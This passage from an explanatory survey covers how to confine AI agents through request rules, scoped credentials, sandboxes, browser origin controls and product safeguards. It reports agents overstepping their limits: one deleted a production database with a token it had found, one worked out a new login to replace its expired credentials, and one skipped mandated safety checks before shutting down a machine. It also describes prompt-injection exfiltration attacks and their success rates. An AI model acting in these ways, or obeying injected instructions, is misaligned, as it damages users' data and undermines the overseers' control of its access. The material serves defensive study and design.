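It would be worse if the address stayed the same but posting a comment also reopened a closed issue. The map would still list the request as PostComment, and the log would look normal. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing a tool's code, its developer's specification and its network traffic from one version to the next, then reviewing any new effect against existing grants. Wei and Xiong would tie each contract to a version of the service. Both approaches work only if someone learns that the service has changed, which is difficult when another company runs it.

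Changing a rule can also have surprising results, especially if the rule limits how often the agent may act. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, a task may delete object A once and object B once. The system searches the permissions in order, and B's comes first. If someone widens that first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and a later attempt to delete B fails. The agent can also now delete A twice. Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that worked under the old permissions still works under the new ones. The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that kept the old sequences working and none of the 30 that broke one.

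Such a certificate doesn't mean the revision is safe. When the researchers raised a limit on sending a report, every old sequence still worked, but the agent could send the report a second time.

### Which rule to use

A safe-methods rule is the best choice when the agent only needs to read, the sites are too numerous or unfamiliar to map, and the user isn't signed in to them. Researching a topic on the public web is a good example. Without a login, a badly built GET link can't change the user's account. The rule is a poor choice for services that use POST for reads, or for an agent that acts through the user's signed-in session on sites whose GET links may make changes.

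A ban on changes is better when nobody can list the requests or tools in advance and the user can repair a mistake. It also suits an organisation that writes and maintains its own tool labels, because a program can then enforce the ban consistently. When a single missed effect could do serious damage, such as deleting a project, a model's judgment is not enough by itself.

A named-action rule is worth the upkeep when an agent has to make changes, works repeatedly on the same few sites, and has someone to maintain the map. A company whose agents comment on issues every day meets all three conditions. For a single task on an unfamiliar site, writing the map could take longer than doing the task by hand.

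Combining the rules makes sense because they mostly make different mistakes. None of the eleven requests is wrongly approved by all three rules. But if all three had to approve every request, the agent could only open the list of issues. Wei and Xiong prove that a chain of checks permits only the effects that every check in it permits. An extra check can therefore prevent harm that the others miss, but it adds its own wrong refusals.

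Each rule is better applied to the part of the task that suits it. For the issue tracker, the user's limit would be the effect rule "change nothing except to post one comment". A named-action rule with a limit of one could enforce this on the project's site, and a safe-methods rule could govern approved image hosts, where the agent has no reason to use other methods. The effect rule would also stay in the model's instructions, where it might prevent a harmful action that the map lists under the wrong name.

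This combination handles every request correctly except the call to the mislabelled tool. A request rule could block that tool only by also blocking the correctly labelled one. But if the tool uses a credential without permission to assign issues, the site will reject the assignment regardless of the tool's label.

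## Limiting credentials and network routes

A target system accepts a credential, such as an access token or a session cookie, as evidence of authority. If an agent's token only permits reading, the system will refuse a deletion regardless of which tool or request the agent uses. Similarly, an agent can't send data to a server it has no network route to. But a credential can only be as narrow as the service allows, and every route the task needs must stay open.

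An accident in late April 2026 shows what an agent can do with a broad credential. A coding agent was working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the hosting account. Railway later recovered the data.

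### A separate identity for the agent

Railway treated the agent's request like any other request with that token. When an agent uses a person's login, the service can't restrict one without restricting the other, and its log doesn't show which of them acted. An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than its user, and an administrator can cut off its access without locking the user out.

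Six security agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which, according to CyberScoop, recommends a verified, cryptographically secured identity for each agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is planning a project on agent identity and authorization. Its draft outline, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

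### Narrow scopes

Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a project, and a project token could cover a single environment. A token for the test environment would not have given access to the live database. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

Unused permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. The paper also notes that agents often pick a tool with more privilege than the job needs.

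Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the effect of narrowing permissions on 600 office tasks from an invented company, with 15 possible permissions weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with granting everything, limiting each agent to the permissions its department might need removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small classifier that predicted permissions from the task description raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks, more than twice the limit Noyan had set beforehand for practical use. The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those the tasks needed. An attacker who can influence the task description can also make the classifier grant too much.

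Google Cloud lets administrators turn a tool's read-only label into an enforced limit. As Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains, a call through Google's Model Context Protocol servers needs one permission to call tools and another for the underlying data. A deny policy can withdraw the first under a stated condition. The example in Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* uses this one:

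```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The expression looks up the tool's label and defaults to "false" if there is none, so the policy blocks unlabelled tools as well as those that write. An administrator can apply the policy to a project, a folder or an organisation. Because Google runs both the tools and the check, its customers don't have to rely on a third party's labels.

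The policy doesn't cover other companies' servers, and its condition applies only to the permission to call tools. An agent that can also run ordinary programs with the same credentials could still change data that way, unless its data permissions are read-only too.

### Short-lived tokens

An expiry time limits how long a lost token is useful. At Railway, it would have prevented the deletion only if the token had expired before the agent found it, because the deletion took a single call.

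Expiry also fails if the agent can obtain a replacement credential. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. When the agent's GitHub token expired, it worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later. No attacker was involved. The agent was trying to finish its task, and it could read the code that was supposed to control its credentials.

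### Credentials the agent never holds

An intermediary can keep the credential and add it to a request after the request leaves the agent's environment. The agent can use GitHub, for example, without seeing the GitHub token, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal the token and the agent cannot accidentally log it. However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that many agent frameworks still guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables.

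Anthropic changed its own hosted service for this reason. Code that Claude wrote originally ran in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, narrower tokens were the obvious remedy, but they would have relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and such assumptions become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic instead moved the tokens out of Claude's reach. For code repositories, the service uses the token while it sets up the sandbox, so Claude can later fetch and send changes without handling it. For custom tools, a proxy fetches the token from a vault and calls the outside service.

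In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report a small test of a vault built by their own company, Corvic AI. All 16 probes gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded, and the credential did not appear in any of the files or environment variables they searched, or in the responses from three sites that echo back whatever they receive. One connector failed because it sent its key in a header when the service expected it in the URL, though nothing leaked.

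The vault hides a token without reducing what the token can do, so an agent that can't read the token can still ask the intermediary to delete something with it. The researchers used their own judgement to score each threat out of 25. With the vault, the score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connector fell only from 20 to 15.

An intermediary is therefore more useful if it also restricts requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare design in which the proxy limits the destination, size and frequency of requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype that replaces access to a secret with permission for a narrowly defined action.

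### Azure SRE Agent: control outside the agent's reach

After the GitHub incident, Microsoft split its agent in two. The model's reasoning runs in a trusted environment, while the code it writes and the tools it uses run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent can install packages and start programs freely inside the microVM, but the code that sets the agent's policy and obtains its credentials is outside it.

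Programs in the microVM log in as usual, but they receive a placeholder instead of a credential. A proxy outside the microVM exchanges the placeholder for a short-lived credential after checking that the placeholder belongs to the current tool call and hasn't been used before, and that the destination and operation are the approved ones. A placeholder for pushing one branch to one GitHub repository won't work for another repository, whereas a domain allowlist would permit both.

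Secrets can still appear in the data the agent reads. The agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

In another incident, which involved no misuse of a credential, an agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. Instead of stopping, the agent relied on its memory of a similar case and shut the machine down. According to Microsoft's post, the agent may now read without approval, must wait for a person's approval before making changes, and can't delete anything.

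A shared agent also raises the confused deputy problem, in which a person with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. Microsoft addresses this by setting the tools, memory and credentials for each session according to the user's role.

The product's documentation describes looser limits in places:

- Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* offers a "Reader" level, but an agent at that level can still close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription. The page also says that customers can remove entire groups of resources from the agent's access, but not individual permissions.
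- If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to lend theirs for one operation. The limit then depends on that administrator's judgement.
- Microsoft's *Security overview* describes an "Autonomous" mode in which the agent uses its own identity directly, without the approval for changes that "Review" mode requires.
- The August post describes outgoing connections as denied by default. Microsoft's *Network integration* lists "Unrestricted" as the default and recommends it only for short-lived test systems without sensitive data.

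A customer who relied on the post alone might therefore have weaker protection than expected. Microsoft has also published no measurements of how often the design prevents harm. It reports two gaps that it has since closed. One let the agent reach a blocked action through a different tool. The other let a tool server expand what it offered after approval without anyone noticing.

### A ceiling that the agent's policy can only lower

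A credential limits which records an agent can reach, but usually doesn't limit the agent to the parts of a record it needs. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put a proxy between the agent and the service to enforce both limits. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. An agent's developer can add a second policy, which can only remove permissions.

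Suppose an agent has to summarise the issues of one engineering project, but its credential can read many projects. The proxy first restricts the agent's query to that project. Before passing the response to the model, the proxy removes records and fields that the policy withholds and masks text that looks like a password. Checking the response matters because a permitted read can return a secret or a hostile instruction, and the exposure can't be undone once either reaches the model.

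In slightly simplified notation, the design guarantees that

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S) and t ∈ T(C) ∩ T(S, A)

where S is the owner's policy, A the agent's policy and C the credential. T stands for the set of exchanges that each of them allows, and t is an exchange that takes place. The first part holds because only the owner's policy can create a permission, and the proxy applies the stricter rule wherever the two policies overlap. The second part holds because the service still enforces the credential's own limits. Both require every call to pass through the proxy, which must identify the agent from something the agent can't alter. Neither helps if the owner sets the ceiling too high.

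The researchers tested the design on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. Four models took part, and the whole study had 3,621 trials. Some agents had no rules about data, some had six written rules in their prompt, and some had those rules plus the proxy:

| Outcome | No rules | Written rules | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
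| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change on the service | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| **Any of these three failures** | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled, permitted or not | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Written rules made the agents more discreet in their answers but barely changed what they read. Adding the proxy to the written rules reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), with each scenario weighted equally. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages helped much less. In trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer and zero with the proxy, because the reviewer saw each message only after the tools had run.

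The drop in fulfilled tasks is harder to interpret. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the scoring counted the requested operation as work to complete even though the policy was supposed to refuse or hold it. Agents' fulfillment rate was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the proxy narrowed the exchange and 90.0% on the five where it changed nothing. Since the tests concentrated on cases where the policy had to act, they don't show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

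Some information still leaked because the agent could infer values that had been removed from responses. In four of 1,065 trials with the full proxy, it worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format. In another, it learned about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches.

### Anthropic's containers, sandboxes and virtual machines

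Credential limits don't protect the files on the machine where an agent runs, or control where it can send them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a different boundary for each of three products:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session, nothing on the user's computer |
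| Claude Code | A sandbox enforced by the user's operating system | Files on the computer, with writing only in the project folder; no network by default |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user selects |

The choice of boundary depends partly on the user. A developer can often judge whether a command is safe, but Cowork is for office workers, so its boundary doesn't rely on their judgement. Users can make a folder read-only, or allow writing without deletion. Their credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a limited token for each session, which can be revoked separately.

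Isolation has drawbacks. At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside but kept code execution inside. Local tool servers also moved outside, so they can reach more than the selected folders. Security software that companies use to monitor their computers also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

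An internal exercise in February 2026 shows why Anthropic wants limits outside the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that check for departures from the user's wishes could not catch it, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the network route or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

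The boundaries have also failed. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, which could launch a program. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before reading or running anything from the project.

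The other failure occurred over a permitted route. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist includes them. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The network check worked as designed and approved the destination. Anthropic added a proxy that lets requests reach its servers only if they carry the session's own token, so a request with someone else's key now fails. The fix combined a network limit with a credential limit because neither alone could distinguish the two accounts.

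Anthropic had written the allowlist proxy itself, and it observes that the widely used isolation software underneath held up better than its own additions.

### What a credential can't express

Most scopes permit more than a task requires. If a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can typically grant only a general permission to make transfers. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer scopes won't solve this. A scope for transfers up to $500 would still let the agent send $499, and no scope fixed in advance can express "a quarter of my balance". Under their alternative, PAuth, each service receives the user's task and works out which call to expect. If the task is to send a quarter of a $400 balance, a payment of $100 goes through, but one of $101 requires the user's approval. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 altered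 calls. But every service would have to adopt it and run a language model to interpret tasks, and the researchers assume that users write tasks unambiguously.

Some services don't offer separate credentials for reading and writing. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that Railway's narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a script that only needed to change a network setting could also delete the data. An intermediary could add the missing restriction, but it would have to read request bodies because Railway's interface uses GraphQL.

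An agent can also misuse a credential that grants only the permissions it needs. Azure SRE Agent was allowed to shut down virtual machines, and removing that permission would have prevented the correct shutdowns as well as the mistaken one. The target system can still make such mistakes easier to reverse. After the PocketOS accident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the company's API now take 48 hours to become final, as they already did on its dashboard. The delay protects against deletions by any token, however broad its permissions, but it can't recall data that an agent has already sent to someone else.

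## Confining a browsing agent to chosen sites

Session cookies, unlike access tokens, can rarely be limited to a subset of the user's permissions. It is therefore more practical to restrict a browsing agent by listing the sites it may read and the sites where it may click and type. Browsers already keep sites apart by restricting scripts, but an agent can move data between pages without a script.

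### The same-origin policy and site isolation

A page's origin is the scheme, host and port in its address. The same-origin policy prevents a script on one page from reading data that belongs to a page with a different origin. Without it, any site a person visited could read their webmail, because the browser would attach the webmail cookie to the script's request. All three parts have to match exactly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give these examples for data from `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`:

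| Page that runs the script | Access | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Allowed | Path only, which doesn't count |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | Refused | Scheme |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | Refused | Host |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | Refused | Port |

Site isolation adds a second barrier. Chrome runs pages from different sites in separate operating-system processes, so a page that exploits a browser flaw still has difficulty reading another site's data from memory. A "site" here is slightly broader than an origin, since two subdomains of `example.com` normally belong to the same site.

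Neither protection restricts the user. A user who copies an address from a shop and pastes it into a form on another site is deliberately moving data across origins, which Wang and colleagues count as authorized. An agent can make the same transfer without anyone deciding that it should. Whatever it reads on one page stays in its interaction history, the record of instructions, observations and replies that the model receives at each step. When the agent later types some of that text into another site, the browser treats the typing as the user's own. The same-origin policy doesn't block this because no script has read anything across origins. The attack on OpenAI's Operator, which began with a GitHub issue, worked this way.

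### How often agents carry data across

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure such transfers. It consists mostly of artificial pages. Ten categories of these pages hold private data, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five imitate sites where data could leak (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information on one page, then gives it a harmless task on another, such as replying to a post. The second page contains an injected instruction to disclose the information. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes the exact data the attacker wanted.

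All five of the tested browsers leaked data. One of them, BrowserOS, is an open-source browser with a built-in agent. When it ran on GPT-5.4, handwritten injections succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs on the Reddit pages, depending on the kind of private data, and in 81% to 100% on the Google Forms pages. The difference may be because the attacker owns the whole form and the user has asked the agent to fill it in. When another model refined the injected text over repeated attempts, the success rate on the Reddit pages rose to between 31% and 73%.

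The researchers had to test commercial browsers by hand, so they ran each combination of pages only three times. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser at the time, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs.

Leaks also happened without an attacker. A page can display another site's page inside a frame, as many do with advertisements. In one test, the user asked the agent to summarise everything on a page that had private data from another site in a frame, and to write the summary in a text box on the page. The agent copied the private data into the box in every run. When the agent instead visited two separate pages in turn, with no injected text, the researchers observed no leaks.

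### Where the browser runs

A developer can reduce what there is to leak by choosing where the agent browses:

| Place | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own signed-in browser | Nothing by itself | Very little, because existing logins work |
| A signed-out profile | The user's accounts | Any task that needs an account |
| A remote browser on another computer | Tabs, cookies and saved passwords on the user's device | Separate logins, and some sites refuse it |
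| A cached index of pages | Data that could leak through live web requests | Current pages, forms and purchases |

Extensions put an agent in the user's own browser. When someone opens the side panel of Claude in Chrome, Claude takes screenshots of the active tab, including any private content on it. Anthropic says that Claude screens its own actions by default and pauses only when something needs approval, though users can choose to review every action. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension and a separate browser inside its desktop app. The extension can use the user's signed-in sessions, while the built-in browser needs its own login and asks before using a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

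OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a "logged out mode" in which the agent couldn't use existing cookies. In a statement reproduced in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended this mode for any task that didn't involve the user's accounts and advised using the signed-in mode only for well-defined actions on "very trusted sites". Signing out doesn't protect private details in the user's request, since the agent can still type them into the wrong page. OpenAI has since moved agentic browsing to the desktop app and the Chrome extension, and *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

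OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a separate computer that OpenAI operates. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it has its own cookies and can't use the open tabs, browsing history, saved passwords or logins in the user's personal browser. A hijacked agent therefore can't reach an account just because the user is signed in to it in their personal browser. But some websites block automated browsers, so a page that opens normally on the user's computer may not open in the cloud browser.

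In July 2026 the cloud browser was also signed out. It accepted no passwords and made no payments, so it could find a flight but couldn't book it. If a site required either, OpenAI stopped the task. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that in late August OpenAI added support for websites that require a login. Once the user signs in to a site, the cloud browser protects that account no better than a local browser would.

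The strictest option is to block live pages entirely. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who face advanced threats, limits browsing to cached copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live request leaves the company's controlled network. An agent could still put private text in a web address, but the request would never reach the attacker's server.

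Injected text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Lockdown Mode* that such text could make an answer less accurate. Data may also leave through connected apps that are left on. With the protection on, users lose agent mode and deep research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft from prompt injection attacks*.

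### Chrome's two sets of origins

Auto browse, Google's agent in Chrome, works in the user's own browser, where it could reach the most accounts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google intends to restore some of the separation between sites. The agent's main model, the planner, reads pages and proposes the next action. Google trains the planner to resist injected instructions and prompts it to favour the user's words over the page's, but still considers it inherently vulnerable. The design therefore relies on other components that don't read pages.

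Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent can read pages from a read-only origin, but can click and type only on a read-writable one. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site could be read-only, while the shop has to be read-writable. Data can then pass from the recipe site to the shop but not the other way. The user's bank is in neither set, so the agent can't read or act on it.

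The read-only set matters more as the number of sites grows. If an agent can read *n* sites and write to *w* of them, data can cross from one site to another along *w*(*n* − 1) routes. Five writable sites give 20 routes, and making four of them read-only leaves four routes, all leading to the one writable site.

The planner can't add to these sets itself. It proposes an origin, and a gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. This function never receives page content, so hostile text can't reach it directly. An injected instruction might cause the planner to propose the user's bank during a search for recipes, but the gating function should reject it. The function would be less likely to reject a hostile site that resembled a recipe site.

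Parker describes several further checks on what enters and leaves:

- **Frames.** If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the sets, Chrome doesn't send the frame's content to the model. A person would see an advertisement there, but the agent receives the page without it. This could also have prevented the leaks that SOPBench produced without an attacker, as long as the gating function judged the frame's origin irrelevant.
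- **Addresses.** When the planner writes an address itself, a deterministic check allows only known, public ones. An address that an attacker has designed to carry private text should fail, because nobody has published that exact address before.
- **Navigation.** Before the agent opens a new origin, a model checks whether the task needs it. The same model checks the destination when a page redirects the browser on its own.
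- **Tools.** The planner may also receive content from tools outside the web. Chrome sorts tool calls into reads and writes and checks that each is appropriate.

Pages that the user explicitly shares with the agent are an exception. The planner can use their content without the gating function's approval, but it still needs that approval to add new origins.

Parker states that Google's first release implemented a simpler version of this design, which tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to learn how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. Parker doesn't explain how that version handles a site the agent only needs to read. If such a site is added to the read-writable set, the agent can also click and type there, and the five-site task has 20 routes again. If reading is unrestricted, a hijacked agent could collect data from any site where the user has signed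 in, and only the limit on writing would contain the agent.

Google's later account doesn't make clear whether this has changed. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) repeats that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but doesn't mention separate sets for reading and writing. It also describes added controls for companies. Access rules for an employee extend to that employee's agent, and Chrome's history labels pages that the agent opened in the background.

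### Chrome's critic and confirmations

An agent can still take an unwanted action on a permitted site, so Chrome also checks individual actions. After the planner proposes a step, a second model called the User Alignment Critic decides whether the step serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page. If the user wants a T-shirt and the planner proposes adding one to the cart, the critic should approve. If the critic rejects a step, it gives the planner feedback so that the planner can try another. After repeated failures, control can return to the user.

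Hiding the page from the critic protects the critic from hostile text but also removes evidence it could use. The critic can reject a payment during a task that involves only reading, but it has much less to go on when the action fits the task and the problem is in the page, such as a mislabeled button. Parker accepts that the critic has less context and argues that its job is also simpler, because it only has to approve or reject. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but the critic is a model and can make mistakes.

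Chrome also asks the user to confirm three kinds of step. The agent needs permission before it opens sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as those for banking or medical information. It also needs permission before signing in through Google's password manager, which never gives the password to the model. Finally, the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, and either ask permission or let the user take the last step. That wording is weaker because no list can contain every consequential button, so the agent or a classifier has to recognise each one.

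While the agent works, another classifier scans every page for injected instructions and can block actions that result from them. The user can follow each step in a log and stop the task. Google tests these layers with automated attacks, focusing on advertisements, social media posts and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as leaked credentials. It also pays up to $20,000 to outsiders who demonstrate a breach. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how many attacks succeed, so outsiders can assess the design but not its performance.

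### SOPGuard: asking before data crosses

Chrome's sets determine which sites a task may involve, but they don't distinguish between types of data, so a medical record can move between the same sites as a shipping address. SOPGuard, a defence that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, checks each transfer.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a database with the page's origin as a label. If the model derives something new from that text, such as a summary or an average, the result inherits the label. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with that page's origin. In notation, if *O* is the set of labels on the text and *o(w)* is the origin of the page *w*, SOPGuard asks the user whenever

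∃ *o* ∈ *O* such that *o* ≠ *o(w)*

Suppose an agent reads a balance at `https://bank.example` and a price at `https://shop.example`, then works out how much money would remain. The answer carries the labels of both sites. If the agent tries to post it at `https://forum.example`, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user a warning that names the origins, with buttons to approve or deny. It lets the user decide rather than blocking the post because users want many transfers of data between sites, such as sending order details to a friend.

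The difficult step is finding out which earlier data a new piece of text came from. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify the sources, because if it attached the label of every site in the agent's history, almost anything typed after the first site would trigger a question.

To test this, the researchers compared the model's labels with labels assigned by people. They scored each answer by dividing the number of origins in both sets by the number in either, so a model that found one of two correct origins and added no others would score 0.5. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight. An extra label can cause an unnecessary question, and a missing one can allow a leak. Some errors have no effect, though, such as missing one of two labels when text from the bank and the shop is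 about to be sent to the forum, because either label would trigger the warning.

On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero, both with and without injected instructions. The researchers count a transfer as authorized once the user approves it, so the result shows that the agent moved no data without asking. It provides little evidence of how well people would respond to those requests.

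Across four benchmarks and three models, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with and without SOPGuard, and running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%. However, the unmodified browser already failed most tasks in some of these benchmarks. On REAL, for example, GPT-5.4 completed about 16% of tasks without SOPGuard and 17% with it. SOPGuard's extra calls to the model also cost money.

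The model that assigns the labels has read the hostile page, so injected text can target the labels too. Chrome's gating function is meant to avoid this weakness. Wang and colleagues tested injected text that targeted both the labels and the agent. In 100 sampled cases, handwritten versions hardly raised the violation rate. Automatically refined versions raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

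As an alternative, they also tested five detectors that look for injected text before the agent acts on it. None combined few misses with few false alarms. WebSentinel, one of the better ones, missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages in any category but wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones. A detector also can't prevent the leaks from frames, since those pages contain nothing hostile.

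### Safeguards in Claude Duet and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI now also sell agents that keep working after the user has left, so nobody may be watching when something goes wrong. Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet to some US subscribers in October 2026. Duet monitors a user's connected apps, drafts messages and completes tasks using a computer and browser in the cloud.

Duet's published safeguards concentrate on what the agent does and what information it sends. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), a classifier checks the agent's actions for steps the user didn't request, and another checks each message for sensitive information. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, reports the rules in more detail:

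| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited even with approval | Opening another person's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts |
| Approval every time | Making payments, creating accounts |
| Approval before acting | Sending potentially sensitive messages, deleting information |
| Never share, even if the user asks | Credentials, full card and bank account numbers, government identification numbers |
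| Share only with explicit consent | Health and financial details |

The approval request shows the action, its destination, any recipients and the content. It appears outside the model, so text on a web page can't be used to answer it. The check for sensitive information also covers files the agent uploads through the browser. If the check blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version. Anthropic acknowledges that the check may miss some private information and flag some harmless messages during the preview.

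These rules cover a gap in Chrome's origin sets because they protect a card number even when the agent would send it to a site the task needs. However, they depend on a classifier recognising private information, whereas an origin label applies to any text from a page, whether or not it looks sensitive.

Duet can't read the user's passwords, cookies or sign-in tokens. The user types a password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to the cloud browser. Attackers could imitate that form, so Anthropic tells users to expect it only during a login they started.

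OpenAI's cloud browser restricts sites directly. By default, ChatGPT asks the user before it opens a new website. In the "Auto approve" setting, it checks the address and asks only if the site seems unsafe. A third setting allows every site, which OpenAI advises against. Users can also allow or block particular sites, and these choices override the general setting.

"Auto approve" is a weaker limit than Chrome's gating function because it checks whether an address is safe, not whether the task needs it. The user's webmail has a safe address, so an injected instruction to open it could pass the check.

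For logins, OpenAI also uses a secure form that hides the password from the model, and a separate model checks the login request for signs of phishing. Even on a site the user has allowed, ChatGPT asks again before a payment, a booking or another action that is hard to reverse. But the user stays logged in for later tasks until the login expires or they clear that site's data. If someone signs in to a utility company's site to compare plans, the agent may still have access to the account during a different task the next week.

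OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, raise the same issue. The company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer for each dot, rules that the user can set, and another check before a dot acts. Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved logins if the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). After one approval, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

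### Where a list of sites stops helping

A list of trusted sites has the same weakness as Codex's domain rules, because strangers can write on many of those sites. A hostile email or customer review reaches the agent through a site the user had to allow for the task.

The harm can also stay within one origin. A social network may keep a user's private settings, public profile and messages from strangers at the same address. *SPIDES* (2026), a study of a rival defence, tested a direct message that told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into the public profile. The agent did so in all 25 runs, and SOPGuard never asked for approval because the data hadn't left the site. Chrome's origin sets would permit the same transfer if the task required writing to that network, so the critic or a confirmation would have to catch it. Rules on named actions, such as CELLMATE's, can separate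 reading messages from editing a profile.

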